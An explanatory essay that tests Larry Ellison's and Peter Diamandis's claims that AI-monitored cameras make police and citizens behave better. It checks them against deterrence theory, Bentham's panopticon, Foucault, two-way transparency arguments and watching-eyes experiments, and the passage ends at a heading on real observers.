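# Does AI surveillance make people behave better? The claims of Larry Ellison and Peter Diamandis and the evidence

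## What Ellison and Diamandis said

AI surveillance means recording people with cameras or other sensors and using software, instead of human viewers, to search the recordings and raise alerts. More than a billion surveillance cameras are in use worldwide, far more than guards could watch, so most footage goes unseen unless somebody has a reason to look it up. Software that can interpret video removes that limit. Its advocates expect it to catch more offenders, and some expect a larger benefit, that people will behave better if they know they are always being watched.

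Two American businessmen have made that case to large audiences. Larry Ellison is the co-founder, chairman and chief technology officer of Oracle, a database and cloud-computing company. Peter Diamandis founded the Xprize Foundation, which runs prize competitions for technical feats. Its first prize, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Impresario Who Sells Prizes*, paid $10 million in 2004 for the first private manned space flight. Ellison spoke in September 2024 about police officers and citizens, while Diamandis wrote in June 2026 about everyone, including governments. News coverage tends to conflate their claims, and Ellison's remarks have recirculated so often that readers can easily mistake them for new ones.

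### The dates

Ellison spoke on 12 September 2024, at a meeting Oracle held for financial analysts. Oracle's (2024) program lists him last, with a question-and-answer session of an hour and a quarter. 404 Media's *Larry Ellison's AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here* has the fullest transcript of his remarks on surveillance, along with a clip of them that lasts under five minutes. He told the analysts that the police would behave as well as they could because the system would watch and record them all the time. He then said that "citizens will be on their best behavior" for the same reason, since the cameras would record and report whatever they did, and called this "unimpeachable".

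Business Insider published the first report a few days later, *Billionaire Larry Ellison says a vast AI-fueled surveillance system can ensure* (2024). On 17 September, Hetzner (2024) wrote in *Larry Ellison predicts rise of the modern surveillance state* that Fortune magazine had asked Oracle for clarification and had received no reply.

The clip resurfaced in January 2025. On January 21, President Donald Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centers in the United States, with Ellison beside him at the White House (Fortune, 2026). Latin Times then quoted Ellison's 2024 remarks at length. The remarks drew attention again that September, when Trump signed an order clearing a deal for TikTok's US business in which Oracle would take part. Ma (2025), in *Larry Ellison once predicted ‘citizens will be on their best behavior’*, considered them newly relevant because Oracle was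 going to oversee the app's algorithm and security.

The oddest reuse of the quote is TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison*, from the start of June 2026. TechRadar correctly dated the remark to September 2024, but printed the sentence about citizens without the one about police. It called the quote "a dire warning on the erosion of privacy" and described Ellison as "clearly concerned". Nothing in the transcript supports that reading. Ellison was describing his own company's equipment to financial analysts, with evident approval.

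Diamandis published his essay on 25 June 2026 and posted a shorter version of its thesis on X, where he wrote that "humans behave better when they're being watched". Novak (2026) criticized him the next day in *Xprize Founder Insists All the New Tech That's Surveilling Humans Makes Us*, published on the technology site Gizmodo. The Next Web published another critical article, *Xprize founder says global surveillance is a good thing*, the same week. Both articles discussed him alongside Ellison. Novak also cited Jamie Siminoff, head of the doorbell-camera company Ring, who predicted in October 2025 that AI and the right amount of technology could bring crime in "normal" neighborhoods close to zero within 12 to 24 months.

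### Ellison's system, step by step

The plan centers on police body cameras. Ellison said Oracle had redesigned the camera as two lenses on a vest, connected to the smartphone the officer already carries. He put the price at $70 and guessed that an ordinary model costs $7,000.

In the system Ellison described, an officer can ask Oracle for two minutes to use the bathroom, or an hour to have lunch with friends, and the camera appears to turn off. "The truth is, we don't really turn it off," Ellison said. The camera keeps recording, but nobody can view that footage without a court order. All other footage goes to headquarters, where AI monitors it continuously. If the software detects an officer doing something wrong, it sets off an alarm and sends a report to "the appropriate person", whether a sheriff, a chief or somebody else with authority to take control.

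Ellison's example was a case in Memphis in which five police officers beat a man to death. With his system, he said, "that can't happen because it'd be on TV at headquarters". The system could prevent such a death in two ways. One is deterrence, in which an officer refrains because he expects to be caught and punished. The other is interruption, in which a chief sees the alert and stops an officer who was not deterred. Interruption depends on how fast the software recognizes a beating, how often it raises false alarms, and whether anyone responds. A study showing that cameras deter officers would therefore be little evidence that interruption works, and a system could succeed at interruption while deterring nobody.

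Ellison said much less about citizens. The transcript has only the one sentence and a remark that squad cars carry cameras too. Business Insider's summary is broader and includes security, doorbell and dashboard cameras among the feeds that AI would analyze. Ellison did not explain how an alert about a citizen would work, who would receive it or what would trigger it.

The plan also includes AI cameras in schools, which would recognize a person who does not belong on campus and immediately alert someone. Drones would follow fleeing cars so that police need not chase them at high speed. A drone could also spot a forest fire and drop down to look for a person near the heat, who might have left a campfire unattended or might be an arsonist.

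Some of the more useful early criticism came from Philip Lukens, a former police chief in Alliance, Nebraska. In Police1's *AI in policing*, he agreed with Ellison that AI could take over much back-office work, but he objected to secretly recording officers' breaks. He wrote that this implies officers have no reasonable expectation of privacy, and that their unions may not know it. He also pointed out that many departments let members of the public ask an officer to switch the camera off, which Ellison had not mentioned, and that a camera that only appears to switch off deceives them as well. He noted that police often have no right to footage from schools, and that even with drones, somebody still has to arrive and intervene.

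### What Oracle has sold

Parts of the system were on the market before Ellison described it. In November 2022, Oracle launched a public-safety suite that combined dispatch, records and jail software with body-worn devices and live video (Oracle, 2022). Oracle (2023) reported that departments in California, Colorado, Minnesota and Texas had chosen it by October 2023. The hardware available by then included a roof-mounted camera bar for patrol cars with a built-in license-plate reader, which logs passing vehicles in a database police can search. Agencies could buy the suite without buying surveillance. Archuleta County, Colorado, began using it in March 2024, and in a release from Oracle (2025) the county's agencies praised the improved dispatch, mapping and report-writing.

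The closest match to Ellison's description is in Wright County, Minnesota. In October 2025 Oracle (2025) announced that 70% of the sheriff's office's 176 sworn staff were using its body cameras and that the rest would follow within two weeks. Live streaming to the command center was planned for "the next phase". According to the trade site Police1, the camera can start recording by itself when a dispatcher sends the officer to a call, uploads video over a cellular connection, and captures footage continuously in the background. An Oracle product manager told the site that if an officer forgets to press record, it is still possible to retrieve as much as five days of footage from a secure portal, and did not mention a court order.

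The AI supervisor that Ellison described is hard to find in Oracle's products. The features that Oracle (2025) announced the same month include a chat assistant that draws charts, dictation of reports by voice, and audible safety alerts. The alerts warn the officer about a person or vehicle flagged by a records check, which is the reverse of what Ellison proposed. Under the contract terms that Oracle (2025) put into effect on 9 October 2025, a customer who orders the wearable camera gets the camera, a SIM card, recording, and a video link to a human colleague, described as "a team member at a remote location". The same terms offer connections to drone cameras and to the cameras of Flock Safety, a large supplier of license-plate readers, so Oracle sells at least some of the linking of camera feeds that Ellison described. Oracle's *The AI-Driven Government Era* (2026), a brochure for state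 and local governments, recommends using AI to "help identify risk" but goes no further.

None of these documents offers software that watches officers and reports their misconduct to a chief, which Ellison's claim about "best behavior" depended on. Oracle may have built such software without advertising it, but the published record shows no such product more than a year after Ellison described it in the present tense. He does not seem to have returned to the subject. The articles that revived the clip in 2025 and 2026 quote only the 2024 session, and when Fortune asked Oracle about it again in September 2025, the company did not immediately respond.

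### Diamandis's essay

Diamandis (2026) begins *Visibility, Transparency & Trust* with hardware and doesn't discuss behavior until the second half. He sorts the world's sensors into six layers, from the top down.

- Space: about 13,800 active satellites in low orbit. Roughly 200 of them belong to Planet, a company that photographs the Earth's land surface and whose next satellites will resolve objects 30 centimeters across.
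- Air: more than a million registered drones in the United States, with delivery drones and "flying cars" to follow.
- Road: self-driving cars. A single Waymo taxi has 13 cameras, 4 laser scanners and 6 radar units.
- Humanoid robots, the newest layer, for which he relies on the manufacturers' own forecasts.
- Pockets: some 7 billion smartphone subscriptions, with 14 to 20 sensors in the average phone.
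- Ground: the billion-plus surveillance cameras, home cameras and doorbells, and industrial sensors on pipelines, factory floors and shipping containers.

He writes that the world has about 21 billion connected devices in total and will have roughly 40 billion by 2030. He expects the "trillion sensors" of his subtitle later, with trillions around 2040. Forty billion devices would need 25 sensors each to reach a trillion, more than he counts in a phone. Many of these devices, such as pressure gauges on pipelines, do not observe people, so the cameras and phones matter far more to a claim about conduct than the total does.

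Diamandis opens the second half with his thesis that people who know someone is watching "behave different, they behave better", and he writes that "we now have hard data proving it". He cites a 2012 trial of police body cameras in Rialto, California, an analysis pooling forty years of research on CCTV (fixed cameras covering streets, car parks, stations or buildings), and scholarship on whether public disclosure reduces corruption. He takes the phrase "civilizing effect" from the body-camera literature. It refers to the proposed tendency of both officers and citizens to restrain themselves when a camera records their encounter.

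The first half of Diamandis's argument describes satellites, robotaxis and humanoids, but none of the studies he cites in the second half involves any of these or used AI to monitor people. The research on corruption concerns published accounts and freedom-of-information laws, which need no sensors. Diamandis is extrapolating from older, simpler kinds of observation to a much denser one. That may turn out to be reasonable, but the "hard data proving it" covers only the older kinds.

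Diamandis turns next to war, and takes his argument from Will Marshall, Planet's chief executive, whom he had interviewed on his podcast that week. Marshall argues that wars have mostly begun when leaders lacked information and guessed wrong, so there should be fewer wars if everyone can see troops massing. His example is Russia's buildup on the Ukrainian border before the 2022 invasion, which newspaper readers everywhere saw in Planet's images. Diamandis concedes, "It didn't stop the invasion," but says it changed the information environment around the war. This is a smaller claim than saying that visibility makes war less likely.

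He also warns that a surveillance state and an accountable democracy "can run on the identical sensor network", and that the difference is who can see and who is seen. He fears a world in which the powerful see everyone and nobody sees them, and writes, "Transparency only builds trust when it points both ways." He tells parents to teach their children that integrity is the best privacy strategy, and to fight for a world where the watching runs in both directions. He closes by asking whether people in such a world will be good by choice or only because of the cameras, but does not answer.

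### Where they differ, and what each was selling

The Next Web called the two visions "structurally identical", which is fair as far as the equipment goes, but they differ on who can see the footage. Ellison spoke of "supervision", and his footage would go through Oracle's computers to a chief or a sheriff. Hetzner read him as putting police and citizens on an equal footing, because cameras would cover both. But the people an officer polices can't see the footage of him just because his chief can, and 404 Media pointed out that the rules on public access to body-camera footage vary from state to state.

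Diamandis wants two-way transparency, in which people who are watched can also watch those watching them. In his account, the enforcers are often citizens, journalists or customers with access to a satellite image. This picture is more attractive than Ellison's, but unlike his, it requires that the watchers can be watched too. Diamandis himself says that trust fails without this. His essay offers no way to achieve it beyond the advice to fight for it, and Novak's main complaint was that opening up the powerful is a political problem that sensors will not solve.

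Both men were promoting a business when they made their claims. Ellison was speaking to Oracle's investors about its products, in a session on where the company's growth would come from. Diamandis built his essay around an interview with Planet's chief executive, and in a closing section of advice he tells investors that "Planet (PL) is one way to play it", using the company's stock symbol. He does not mention there whether he owns the stock. The promotion doesn't make their claims false, but it is a reason to look up the studies rather than rely on the summary of them.

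### Four claims, and how to test them

Without the forecasts about hardware, the two statements come down to four claims that evidence can bear on.

1. Police behave better. Both men say so. Researchers can count uses of force, complaints and proven misconduct. Ellison's version includes live AI supervision, so results from ordinary body cameras test it only in part.
2. Citizens behave better. Both say this too, and here the usual measures are recorded crime and traffic offenses. There is a complication in the word "better". People may also give up lawful speech, reading or association because someone may be watching, which is known as a chilling effect, and on camera that can look just like good conduct.
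3. Governments become less corrupt and less warlike. This is Diamandis's claim alone (with Marshall behind the part about war).
4. The record is "unimpeachable". This one is Ellison's. If he meant only that video is hard to deny, it is a modest claim. But his system acts on what software makes of the video, so the software has to be right as well, and the people who control the archive have to use it honestly. 404 Media objected that facial recognition has already misidentified a number of Black men.

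The studies that bear on these claims are of several kinds, and they differ in how much they can prove.

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign which people, shifts or places are observed. With enough cases, the observed and unobserved groups should be alike in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If the groups then behave differently, the observation is probably the cause. Rialto was a trial of this kind, in which officers' shifts were randomly assigned to have cameras or not. (Diamandis also calls it a "natural experiment", but that term means a study of a change that researchers did not assign.) A trial can still mislead if the events it counts are rare, because a few incidents more or less can look like a large effect. It also tests only the arrangement the researchers set up, in that place and for that long. Researchers cannot randomly assign governments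 to satellite surveillance.

A before-and-after study compares people or places before and after monitoring begins, but other things change in that time too. Cities often install cameras where crime has just jumped, and after a jump crime tends to fall back with or without cameras. The better studies therefore add a similar place without cameras. Suppose thefts fall from 100 to 80 in a car park with new cameras, and from 100 to 90 in a comparable one without. Thefts fell by 20% in the first car park, but they would probably have fallen to about 90 anyway, and 80 is only 11% fewer than 90. Even that figure depends on the two car parks being comparable.

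A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies of one question, usually giving more weight to the larger and more precise ones. It can detect an effect too small for any single study to establish, and it keeps one striking result from dominating the discussion. But if most of the studies share a bias, the pooled figure will share it and look more certain than it should. An average can also hide differences that matter more than the average itself. For example, if cameras cut crime sharply in car parks and hardly at all in city centers, the pooled figure would understate the effect in car parks and overstate it in city centers.

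Much of the available evidence on the claims about governments and the honesty of the record consists of single cases. A documented case of an officer misusing a camera database proves that such misuse happens, but not how often, because nobody knows how many searches were proper or how many abuses went undetected.

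## Why being watched might change behavior

Neither Ellison nor Diamandis said much about why being recorded should improve people's conduct. Ellison claimed that constant recording leads to "best behavior" without explaining how, and Diamandis's closest thing to an explanation is his remark that "Nobody wants to be the person on the tape." Older writers explained the connection in more detail, but they disagree about what changes a person's mind, and so about which kinds of surveillance should work.

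### Deterrence

The standard economic account is Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. Becker treats crime as a choice like any other. A person offends if he expects to get more from the offense than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Offenders may have the same basic motives as other people but face different costs and benefits. Deterrence depends on the probability of conviction and the punishment. For somebody indifferent to risk, only the product of the two matters, so a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters him as much as a certain fine of $100.

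If all offenders were like that, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish those few severely, because catching people takes police, judges and juries. Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance of conviction. He also noted that better technology, such as wiretapping and "computer control", makes any given level of enforcement cheaper. At the time, wages made up 85 to 90% of police costs. Software that does the watching reduces the need for that labor, so in principle a government could use it to lower penalties and still deter as much crime as before. Neither Ellison nor Diamandis proposed lowering penalties.

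Raising the odds of being caught also seems to work better than raising the penalty. Becker reported that judges already believed this, though in his model it holds only if offenders enjoy risk. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the later evidence and concluded that the deterrent is the certainty of being caught. One study he relies on found almost no drop in offending in Florida at age 18, when young people move to adult courts and face harsher sentences. Another found that California's "three strikes" law reduced arrests by about 20% among people who faced a very long sentence for their next serious felony, but the cost of the prison time probably far exceeded the benefit.

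However, certainty works only if something unpleasant follows, even if it is not harsh. Nagin describes a randomized trial of ways to make people pay overdue court fines, in which the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive. The researchers called the effect "the miracle of the cells", and Nagin points out that they did not call it the miracle of certainty.

### A worked example

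Becker's basic model leaves out penalties on innocent people, although he noted that it could include arrests and trials that end without a conviction. The omission is serious for automated surveillance, because software that scans everyone can mistake any innocent person for an offender.

Let p be the chance that an offender pays a penalty, q the chance that an innocent person pays it, and S the size of the penalty. Offending costs p × S on average. Obeying the law costs q × S, which is more than nothing if the system makes mistakes. The incentive to obey is the difference:

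(p − q) × S

Somebody who cares only about average costs will obey if this is larger than what he would gain by offending.

Suppose a builder drives home every day along a quiet lane. He can dump a load of rubble there and save the $60 a landfill would charge. The fine for dumping is $1,000. The town can enforce the ban in several ways.

| Arrangement | p | q | Incentive to obey |
|---|---|---|---|
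| Occasional police patrols | 2% | 0% | $20 |
| Cameras with accurate software | 20% | 1% | $190 |
| Cameras with software that often mistakes a parked truck for a dumper | 20% | 15% | $50 |
| Accurate software, but the town acts on one alert in ten | 2% | 0.1% | $19 |

Under the patrols, dumping the rubble saves him $60 and costs him $20 on average, so he does it. He stops if the cameras are accurate but not if they are inaccurate. Inaccurate cameras make him ten times as likely to pay for dumping as the patrols did, but staying honest would spare him too little to outweigh the $60. In the last case the software is excellent, but dumping leaves him slightly better off than it did before the town bought it.

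This is the best theoretical case for AI surveillance, but it also shows that case's limits. Software can cheaply raise the chance of detection, but p is the chance of a penalty. Nagin describes that as a chain of probabilities, including the chance that the police apprehend the offender and the chance that a court convicts him if they do. AI raises the chance of apprehension. If prosecutors or police chiefs are already short of time, more alerts may only add to their backlog.

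The formula also measures deterrence but not fairness. If 10,000 trucks use the lane and 100 of their drivers dump rubble, the accurate software in the table would fine 20 dumpers and 99 innocent drivers. If it deterred half the dumpers, it would fine 10 dumpers and still about 100 innocent drivers. Human reviewers could catch many of the mistakes, but the software was supposed to remove the expense of their time.

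### Bentham's inspection house

Strictly speaking, p in the formula is the chance as the builder perceives it, since a camera he doesn't know about cannot restrain him. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham built a theory of management on that point. He set it out in letters that he wrote while visiting his brother Samuel in Russia in 1786–87 and published in 1791. He credited Samuel with the idea for the building they describe.

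Bentham's panopticon is a ring of cells around a central lodge. A window in the outer wall of each cell lights it from behind, so an inspector in the lodge can see the prisoner, while blinds and partitions keep the prisoner from seeing whether anyone is in the lodge. Bentham wrote in *Panopticon; or the Inspection-House* that ideally every person would be under inspection at every instant. Since this was impossible, the next best thing was for each person always to have reason to believe he was being watched, and no way to find out if he wasn't. Bentham thought the principle would suit factories, hospitals and schools as well as prisons, and the first benefit he promised in his preface was "Morals reformed".

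Bentham did not think a bluff would be enough, though. He wrote that people would try slight transgressions, move on to more serious ones if nothing happened, and soon learn to tell a loose inspection from a strict one. So he wanted each prisoner actually watched for as much of the time as possible. One keeper in his building could oversee 96 prisoners, or 288 in the tallest version, but could not attend to them all at once. Software comes much closer to constant inspection, the ideal Bentham had ruled out as impossible. By his reasoning, it should also make people believe more strongly that they are being watched, provided that something happens when they test it.

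Bentham distinguished his plan from the ear of Dionysius, a device for overhearing unsuspecting prisoners. That device was meant for detection, while his plan was meant for prevention and so required that prisoners know about it. Ellison's camera that only appears to switch off could serve either purpose, depending on what the officer believes. If he thinks it is off, the footage may catch him later but cannot restrain him at the time. If he knows it is still running, it can restrain him, but then he has no private lunch break.

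Bentham presented no test of any of this. He wrote that it would have to be judged by experience, but after years of delay the British authorities rejected the prison he wanted to build.

### Foucault and self-policing

In *Discipline & Punish*, the French philosopher Foucault (1977) used the same building as a model of how modern institutions control people. He did not dispute that it would work. A prisoner who can always see the tower but never tell whether anyone is in it behaves as though someone is, so surveillance is "permanent in its effects, even if it is discontinuous in its action". Because the prisoner applies the rules to himself, the prison can do without most of its chains and heavy locks.

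Foucault argues that it makes no difference who operates the Panopticon or why. The director's servants could do it, or a curious visitor, or somebody who takes pleasure in spying. People who police themselves will avoid whatever they think the watcher dislikes, even if it is lawful, so Foucault's account would also explain a chilling effect.

Becker's offender weighs the gain from a crime against the expected punishment, so he should go back to offending once the camera is removed. Foucault's prisoner might keep obeying if obedience has become a habit. But he still believes that someone in the tower may be watching him, so Foucault's account does not settle what happens when people know that the watching has stopped.

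### Reputation, and an objection

People also care what others think of them. Nagin uses this to explain why certainty deters more than severity. Whatever the sentence, an arrest alone can bring censure from family and friends and a loss of social and economic standing, and he notes that these informal penalties may far exceed the formal ones. If the builder in the example would also lose $3,000 of work when customers heard that he dumps rubble, the total penalty would be $4,000. A 2% chance of being caught would then carry an expected penalty of $80, so he would pay for the landfill even without cameras.

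How a recording affects someone's reputation depends on who sees it and what they approve of. A satellite image on a newspaper's front page reaches a very large audience, while body-camera footage reviewed only by software and a police chief reaches almost no one. An officer whose colleagues admire roughness could even gain standing from a recording that would disgrace him elsewhere.

Boing Boing's *TED-stage futurist/longevity salesman says mass surveillance will make us behave*, a reply to Diamandis's essay, attacks this reasoning most directly. It argues that people respond to consequences rather than to being seen, and that shame does not make them good. On this view, police officers in Rialto restrained themselves because a recording could get them fired and sued. The article then cites Rodney King, whom Los Angeles police beat on video in 1991, and George Floyd, whom Minneapolis officer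 Derek Chauvin murdered on video nearly thirty years later.

The formula supports much of this. If S is zero, or if p is zero because nobody acts on the footage, cameras give an officer no reason to hold back, however many there are. But this is an argument for deterrence, and it doesn't refute Diamandis's factual claim where cameras do bring consequences. Boing Boing's dismissal of shame is less convincing, because disgrace is also a consequence, and for some people it is worse than a fine.

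The Chauvin case is better evidence than the King beating. A bystander filmed the King beating from a balcony, apparently without the officers' knowledge, so we can learn little from it about how people behave when they know they are on camera. Chauvin could see people filming him from a few feet away. He presumably did not expect to be punished, but a jury later convicted him of murder. His case shows that an obvious camera can fail to deter, but not how often cameras succeed, because there is no record of the beatings they prevented.

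### Could watching make people worse?

Surveillance may weaken the motives of people who already refrain from something because they think it is wrong. They may take a camera as a sign that nobody trusts them, or stop feeling responsible for upholding the rule because the camera is there to enforce it. Economists call this crowding out.

If the builder's conscience counts for as much with him as a $50 charge would, his reasons to obey under the patrols come to $70 ($20 of deterrence and $50 of conscience), more than the $60 he saves by dumping. If accurate cameras then raise the deterrence to $190 and his conscience falls to nothing, he still obeys, and a study that counted dumping would show no harm. But when the cameras break, only the $20 of deterrence is left, and he dumps rubble that he would have taken to the landfill before the town installed them. If the cameras had been weak, raising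 p only from 2% to 4%, he would have started dumping while they were still running.

Experiments can test whether conscience shrinks in this way, and by how much. Being watched could also strengthen it. Bentham expected that pupils in a school built on his plan would come to work steadily out of habit and stop fearing the master's presence. A driver who has kept to the speed limit for ten years because of cameras may no longer want to speed.

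Bentham also raised objections to his own idea in his letter on schools. He asked whether unremitting pressure might weaken a child's mind as constant bandages weaken the body. He also asked whether children would lose the training in self-government that they get from their own quarrels and temptations, and whether the result might be "a set of machines under the similitude of men". He answered that people could call them machines if they liked, so long as they were happy. In that reply he considered the children's welfare, but not how they would behave after leaving the school.

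Diamandis's closing question, about being good by choice, raises the same issue. The answer might not affect how many people break the rules where surveillance is complete and penalties are reliable, but it would matter wherever surveillance fails. It would also matter for conduct such as helping a stranger or admitting a mistake, because software that looks for violations will not detect when people stop doing these things.

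His advice to live "so that being seen costs you nothing" also assumes that the system never makes mistakes. With the inaccurate cameras in the example, a perfectly honest builder pays an average of $150 per trip down the lane.

### Watching the watchers

The discussion so far has left out the watchers' own behavior, as if they would use what they see only to enforce good rules. Bentham thought his building would prevent abuse by the watchers, because the head keeper could see his subordinates as easily as the prisoners, and the public could walk in and inspect the head keeper. He called these visitors "the great open committee of the tribunal of the world". Late in life, in his *Constitutional Code*, he reversed the arrangement so that citizens and newspapers would watch ministers, and only while the ministers were on duty.

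The science-fiction writer David Brin has made the fullest modern case for two-way transparency, beginning with his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*. He asks readers to imagine two cities with cameras everywhere, one where only the authorities can look and another where everyone can, and citizens use that power to hold officials to account. He later offered Singapore and Estonia as real examples. He wrote that Singapore's government was installing sensors across the island and could use the data for law enforcement without a court's approval. In Estonia, citizens learned who had opened their records, and officials had to answer questions about why.

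Brin argues that universal visibility is unavoidable, though he does not claim it is pleasant. In his view, governments and companies will get the tools whatever the public says, and people cannot hide from them when gait, irises and even hand proportions can identify a person. People can still demand to watch those who watch them, and he considers the right to film the police the most important recent gain for civil liberties.

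His proposal needs several conditions, some of which he states himself. Citizens have to learn when somebody has looked at their data. Officials have to explain themselves, with exceptions only for such things as defense and short-term police investigations. The public has to make a habit of supervising officials, get angry when they refuse, and reward whistle-blowers. In the formula, these conditions raise p for the watchers. But Boing Boing's objection applies here too, because a higher p does nothing if officials who abuse their access are never punished.

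Other doubts concern power that does not come from information. An online essay defending Brin's idea, which shares the title of his book, *The Transparent Society*, drew some good criticism from readers. One expected governments to expose ordinary people while those at the top kept their privacy on grounds of national security. Another asked how much it helps to watch the police when they still have all the guns, and pointed out that a majority can persecute a minority in full view. The essay also relays a point from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, that somebody can pay or punish people for their votes if a public record shows how each person voted. So at least some institutions work only because one act stays secret, and a workable version of Brin's city would have to protect them.

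The same essay draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose argument for AI-assisted mass surveillance is easy to confuse with Diamandis's. Bostrom worries that somebody may discover an easy way to cause mass death, such as a virus that one person could make with common laboratory equipment. A few unbalanced people could then destroy civilization, and watching everyone might be the only way to stop them in time. The surveillance would have to interrupt almost every such person, but it would not have to make anyone behave better from day to day. A network that prevented a third of thefts would succeed by Diamandis's standard, but Bostrom would have to consider it useless if it overlooked one virus-maker. For the same reason, a finding that cameras have no effect on theft would not refute Bostrom's argument.

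### What a study could check

These accounts overlap, but each implies something that researchers could find to be false.

| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Conduct improves as penalties for offenders become more certain, and less so if the innocent pay too | The same improvement whether or not anyone acts on the recordings |
| Bentham's inspection | Belief in a watcher is enough at first, but people test it and lax watching loses its effect | Dummy cameras that work as well as real ones for years |
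| Foucault's self-policing | People also give up lawful conduct that they think the watcher dislikes | A change only in the offense that the cameras target |
| Reputation | The effect depends on who will see the recording | The same effect for public footage as for footage that nobody sees |
| Loss of inner motives | Conduct becomes worse than it was at the start once the watching ends | A return to the starting level, or a lasting improvement |
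| Two-way transparency | Officials abuse their access less where citizens can see and punish abuse | As much abuse where citizens have those powers as where they do not |

A trial that only turns on cameras and counts offenses would leave most of these questions open, because deterrence, self-policing and concern for reputation would all reduce offenses. The drop could also hide a loss of people's inner motives to behave well. To separate these effects, researchers would have to vary the penalty and the audience independently, and keep counting offenses after removing the cameras.

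## Laboratory and workplace studies of people who know they are watched

Psychologists have tested whether people behave better when watched even if they face no penalty and, in some studies, nobody is watching. For example, a photograph of a pair of eyes cannot identify anyone, report a theft or impose a fine. If people still behave better in front of one, then feeling watched affects behavior by itself, and Diamandis's thesis could be true even without deterrence.

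### Pictures of eyes

The best-known experiment took place in a university coffee room, where people paid for their drinks through an honesty box. In *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting*, Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006) found that people paid nearly three times as much when the picture above the box showed a pair of eyes as when it showed flowers. The picture of eyes did not make anyone more likely to be caught, so it gave a purely self-interested person no additional reason to pay.

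The researchers knew how much money came in but not who paid, so the eyes may have shamed freeloaders into paying or led people who always paid to add a little more. Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019), in *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?*, left the experiment out of their review for that reason. Carbon and Hesslinger (2011), in *Bateson et al.’s (2006) Cues-of-Being-Watched Paradigm Revisited*, re-examined the procedure and statistics and tried to repeat the result. They concluded that their findings as a whole did not unequivocally support the claim about eyes.

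In 2016, the psychologist Stefanie Northover and three colleagues published a broader challenge, *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*. Many of the experiments they pooled used the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give to another, who has no say. One of their two meta-analyses compared the average amounts that people gave with and without the eyes. It covered 26 experiments with about 2,700 participants, according to Fradera (2016), in *Two meta-analyses find no evidence that “Big Brother” eyes boost generosity*, and the difference was close to zero. The other covered 27 experiments, looked only at whether people gave anything at all, and also found no effect.

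In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, Nettle (2022) defends the coffee-room result. He argues that everyone in a laboratory knows the experimenter is watching, and most people are already fairly generous, so a picture of eyes can't add much. He expects eyes to work where people don't know they are in an experiment, few real onlookers are around, and most people would not otherwise bother. Studies by his students fit this pattern, as does one of charitable giving in a Japanese tavern. He also writes that he knows of no direct attempt to repeat the coffee-room experiment, although Carbon and Hesslinger had published theirs eleven years earlier.

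Nettle's argument is a good reason not to treat the laboratory failures as decisive, but at least one field experiment also counts against him. Koornneef, Dariel and colleagues (2018), in *Surveillance cues do not enhance altruistic behavior among anonymous strangers*, tested people who did not know they were being monitored and found that surveillance cues did not make them more altruistic. The paper also suggests that participants in the early successful laboratory studies may have taken the eyes as a hint about what the experimenter hoped to see, and acted accordingly.

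Newer experiments have mostly found no effect. In *No effect of 'watching eyes'* (2021), a replication with 355 people, neither eye images nor making people's choices public increased giving. *Revisiting the Watching-Eyes Effect in the Ultimatum Game*, published since 2025, found in two online studies that eye images had no reliable effect on how fairly people played a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Another recent paper, *Imagined eye cue increased altruistic behavior toward charity instead of stranger*, found an increase in the amount people intended to give to charity, but not in the amount they intended to give to a stranger.

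### The 35% figure

The eyes may reduce misconduct more than they increase generosity. Dear and colleagues expected this partly because of experiments by Klein and Epley, in which people judged a fictional man, Tom, by how much he had paid for a ticket to a charity concert. They rated him as warmer if he paid the suggested amount than if he paid less, but paying more than that did not raise their rating further. People who care about their reputation therefore have a strong reason to avoid looking like cheats but only a weak one to be especially generous. If this is right, surveillance should do more to suppress visible wrongdoing than to encourage kindness.

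Dear and colleagues pooled 15 experiments on antisocial behavior such as littering, lying, bribery, bicycle theft and dog fouling, and reported that images of eyes reduce it by 35%. They give the total number of participants as 2,035, but the groups in their table add up to about 3,600.

The 35% is a fall in the odds of misbehaving, not in the number of people who misbehave. About 40% of people in the control groups behind the estimate misbehaved, so the odds were 40 to 60. Reducing those odds by 35% makes them 26 to 60, or about 30 people in 100. The eyes would therefore stop roughly ten people in every 100 from misbehaving, a quarter of those who otherwise would.

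The estimate also depends on how the studies are combined. Dear and colleagues combined them four ways, three of which gave 35 or 36%, while the fourth gave 12%. The fourth added three field studies whose posters also told people in words that they were being watched, and it assumed that the effect was the same size in every experiment. That assumption is implausible because the experiments differed so much. A model that lets the effect vary gives 35% for all 15 studies, but with a wide margin of error, from about 10% to 53%.

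Individual results vary accordingly. In a café, 19% of people littered when the posters on the wall had eyes, against 36% when they did not. But drivers were more likely to leave their engines running in front of eyes (80% against 68%). Nettle counts the largest study, of posters against dog fouling by the charity Keep Britain Tidy, as a success for the eyes, while Dear and colleagues count it as a slight failure. In Dear and colleagues' table, fouling fell by 50% at the sites with posters and by 44% in areas next to them, which would make the study a slight success if the columns are labelled correctly.

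The idea has entered public policy despite these doubts. West Midlands Police put images of eyes on 100 buses in 2006, and the British government's 2017 litter strategy recommended using such images.

*How do eye cues affect behaviors?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest meta-analysis so far, combining 216 results from 91 articles on generosity, misconduct and other behavior. It found a small but real effect. If half of a group would do the right thing anyway, the effect implies that about 56% would do it with eye cues present. The effect did not differ significantly between kinds of behavior or types of experiment, which leaves little support for either Dear's or Nettle's explanation of the inconsistent results.

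Pictures of eyes therefore seem to have a slight influence on average, and often none that an experiment can detect. The effect may also wear off. Sparks and Barclay titled their 2013 paper on the subject *Eye images increase generosity, but not for long*. Bentham would have expected this, since he thought people would soon see through a bluff. None of this counts strongly against Ellison or Diamandis, because both were talking about real recording. But it does make it unlikely that a camera nobody monitors will improve conduct for long.

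### Real observers

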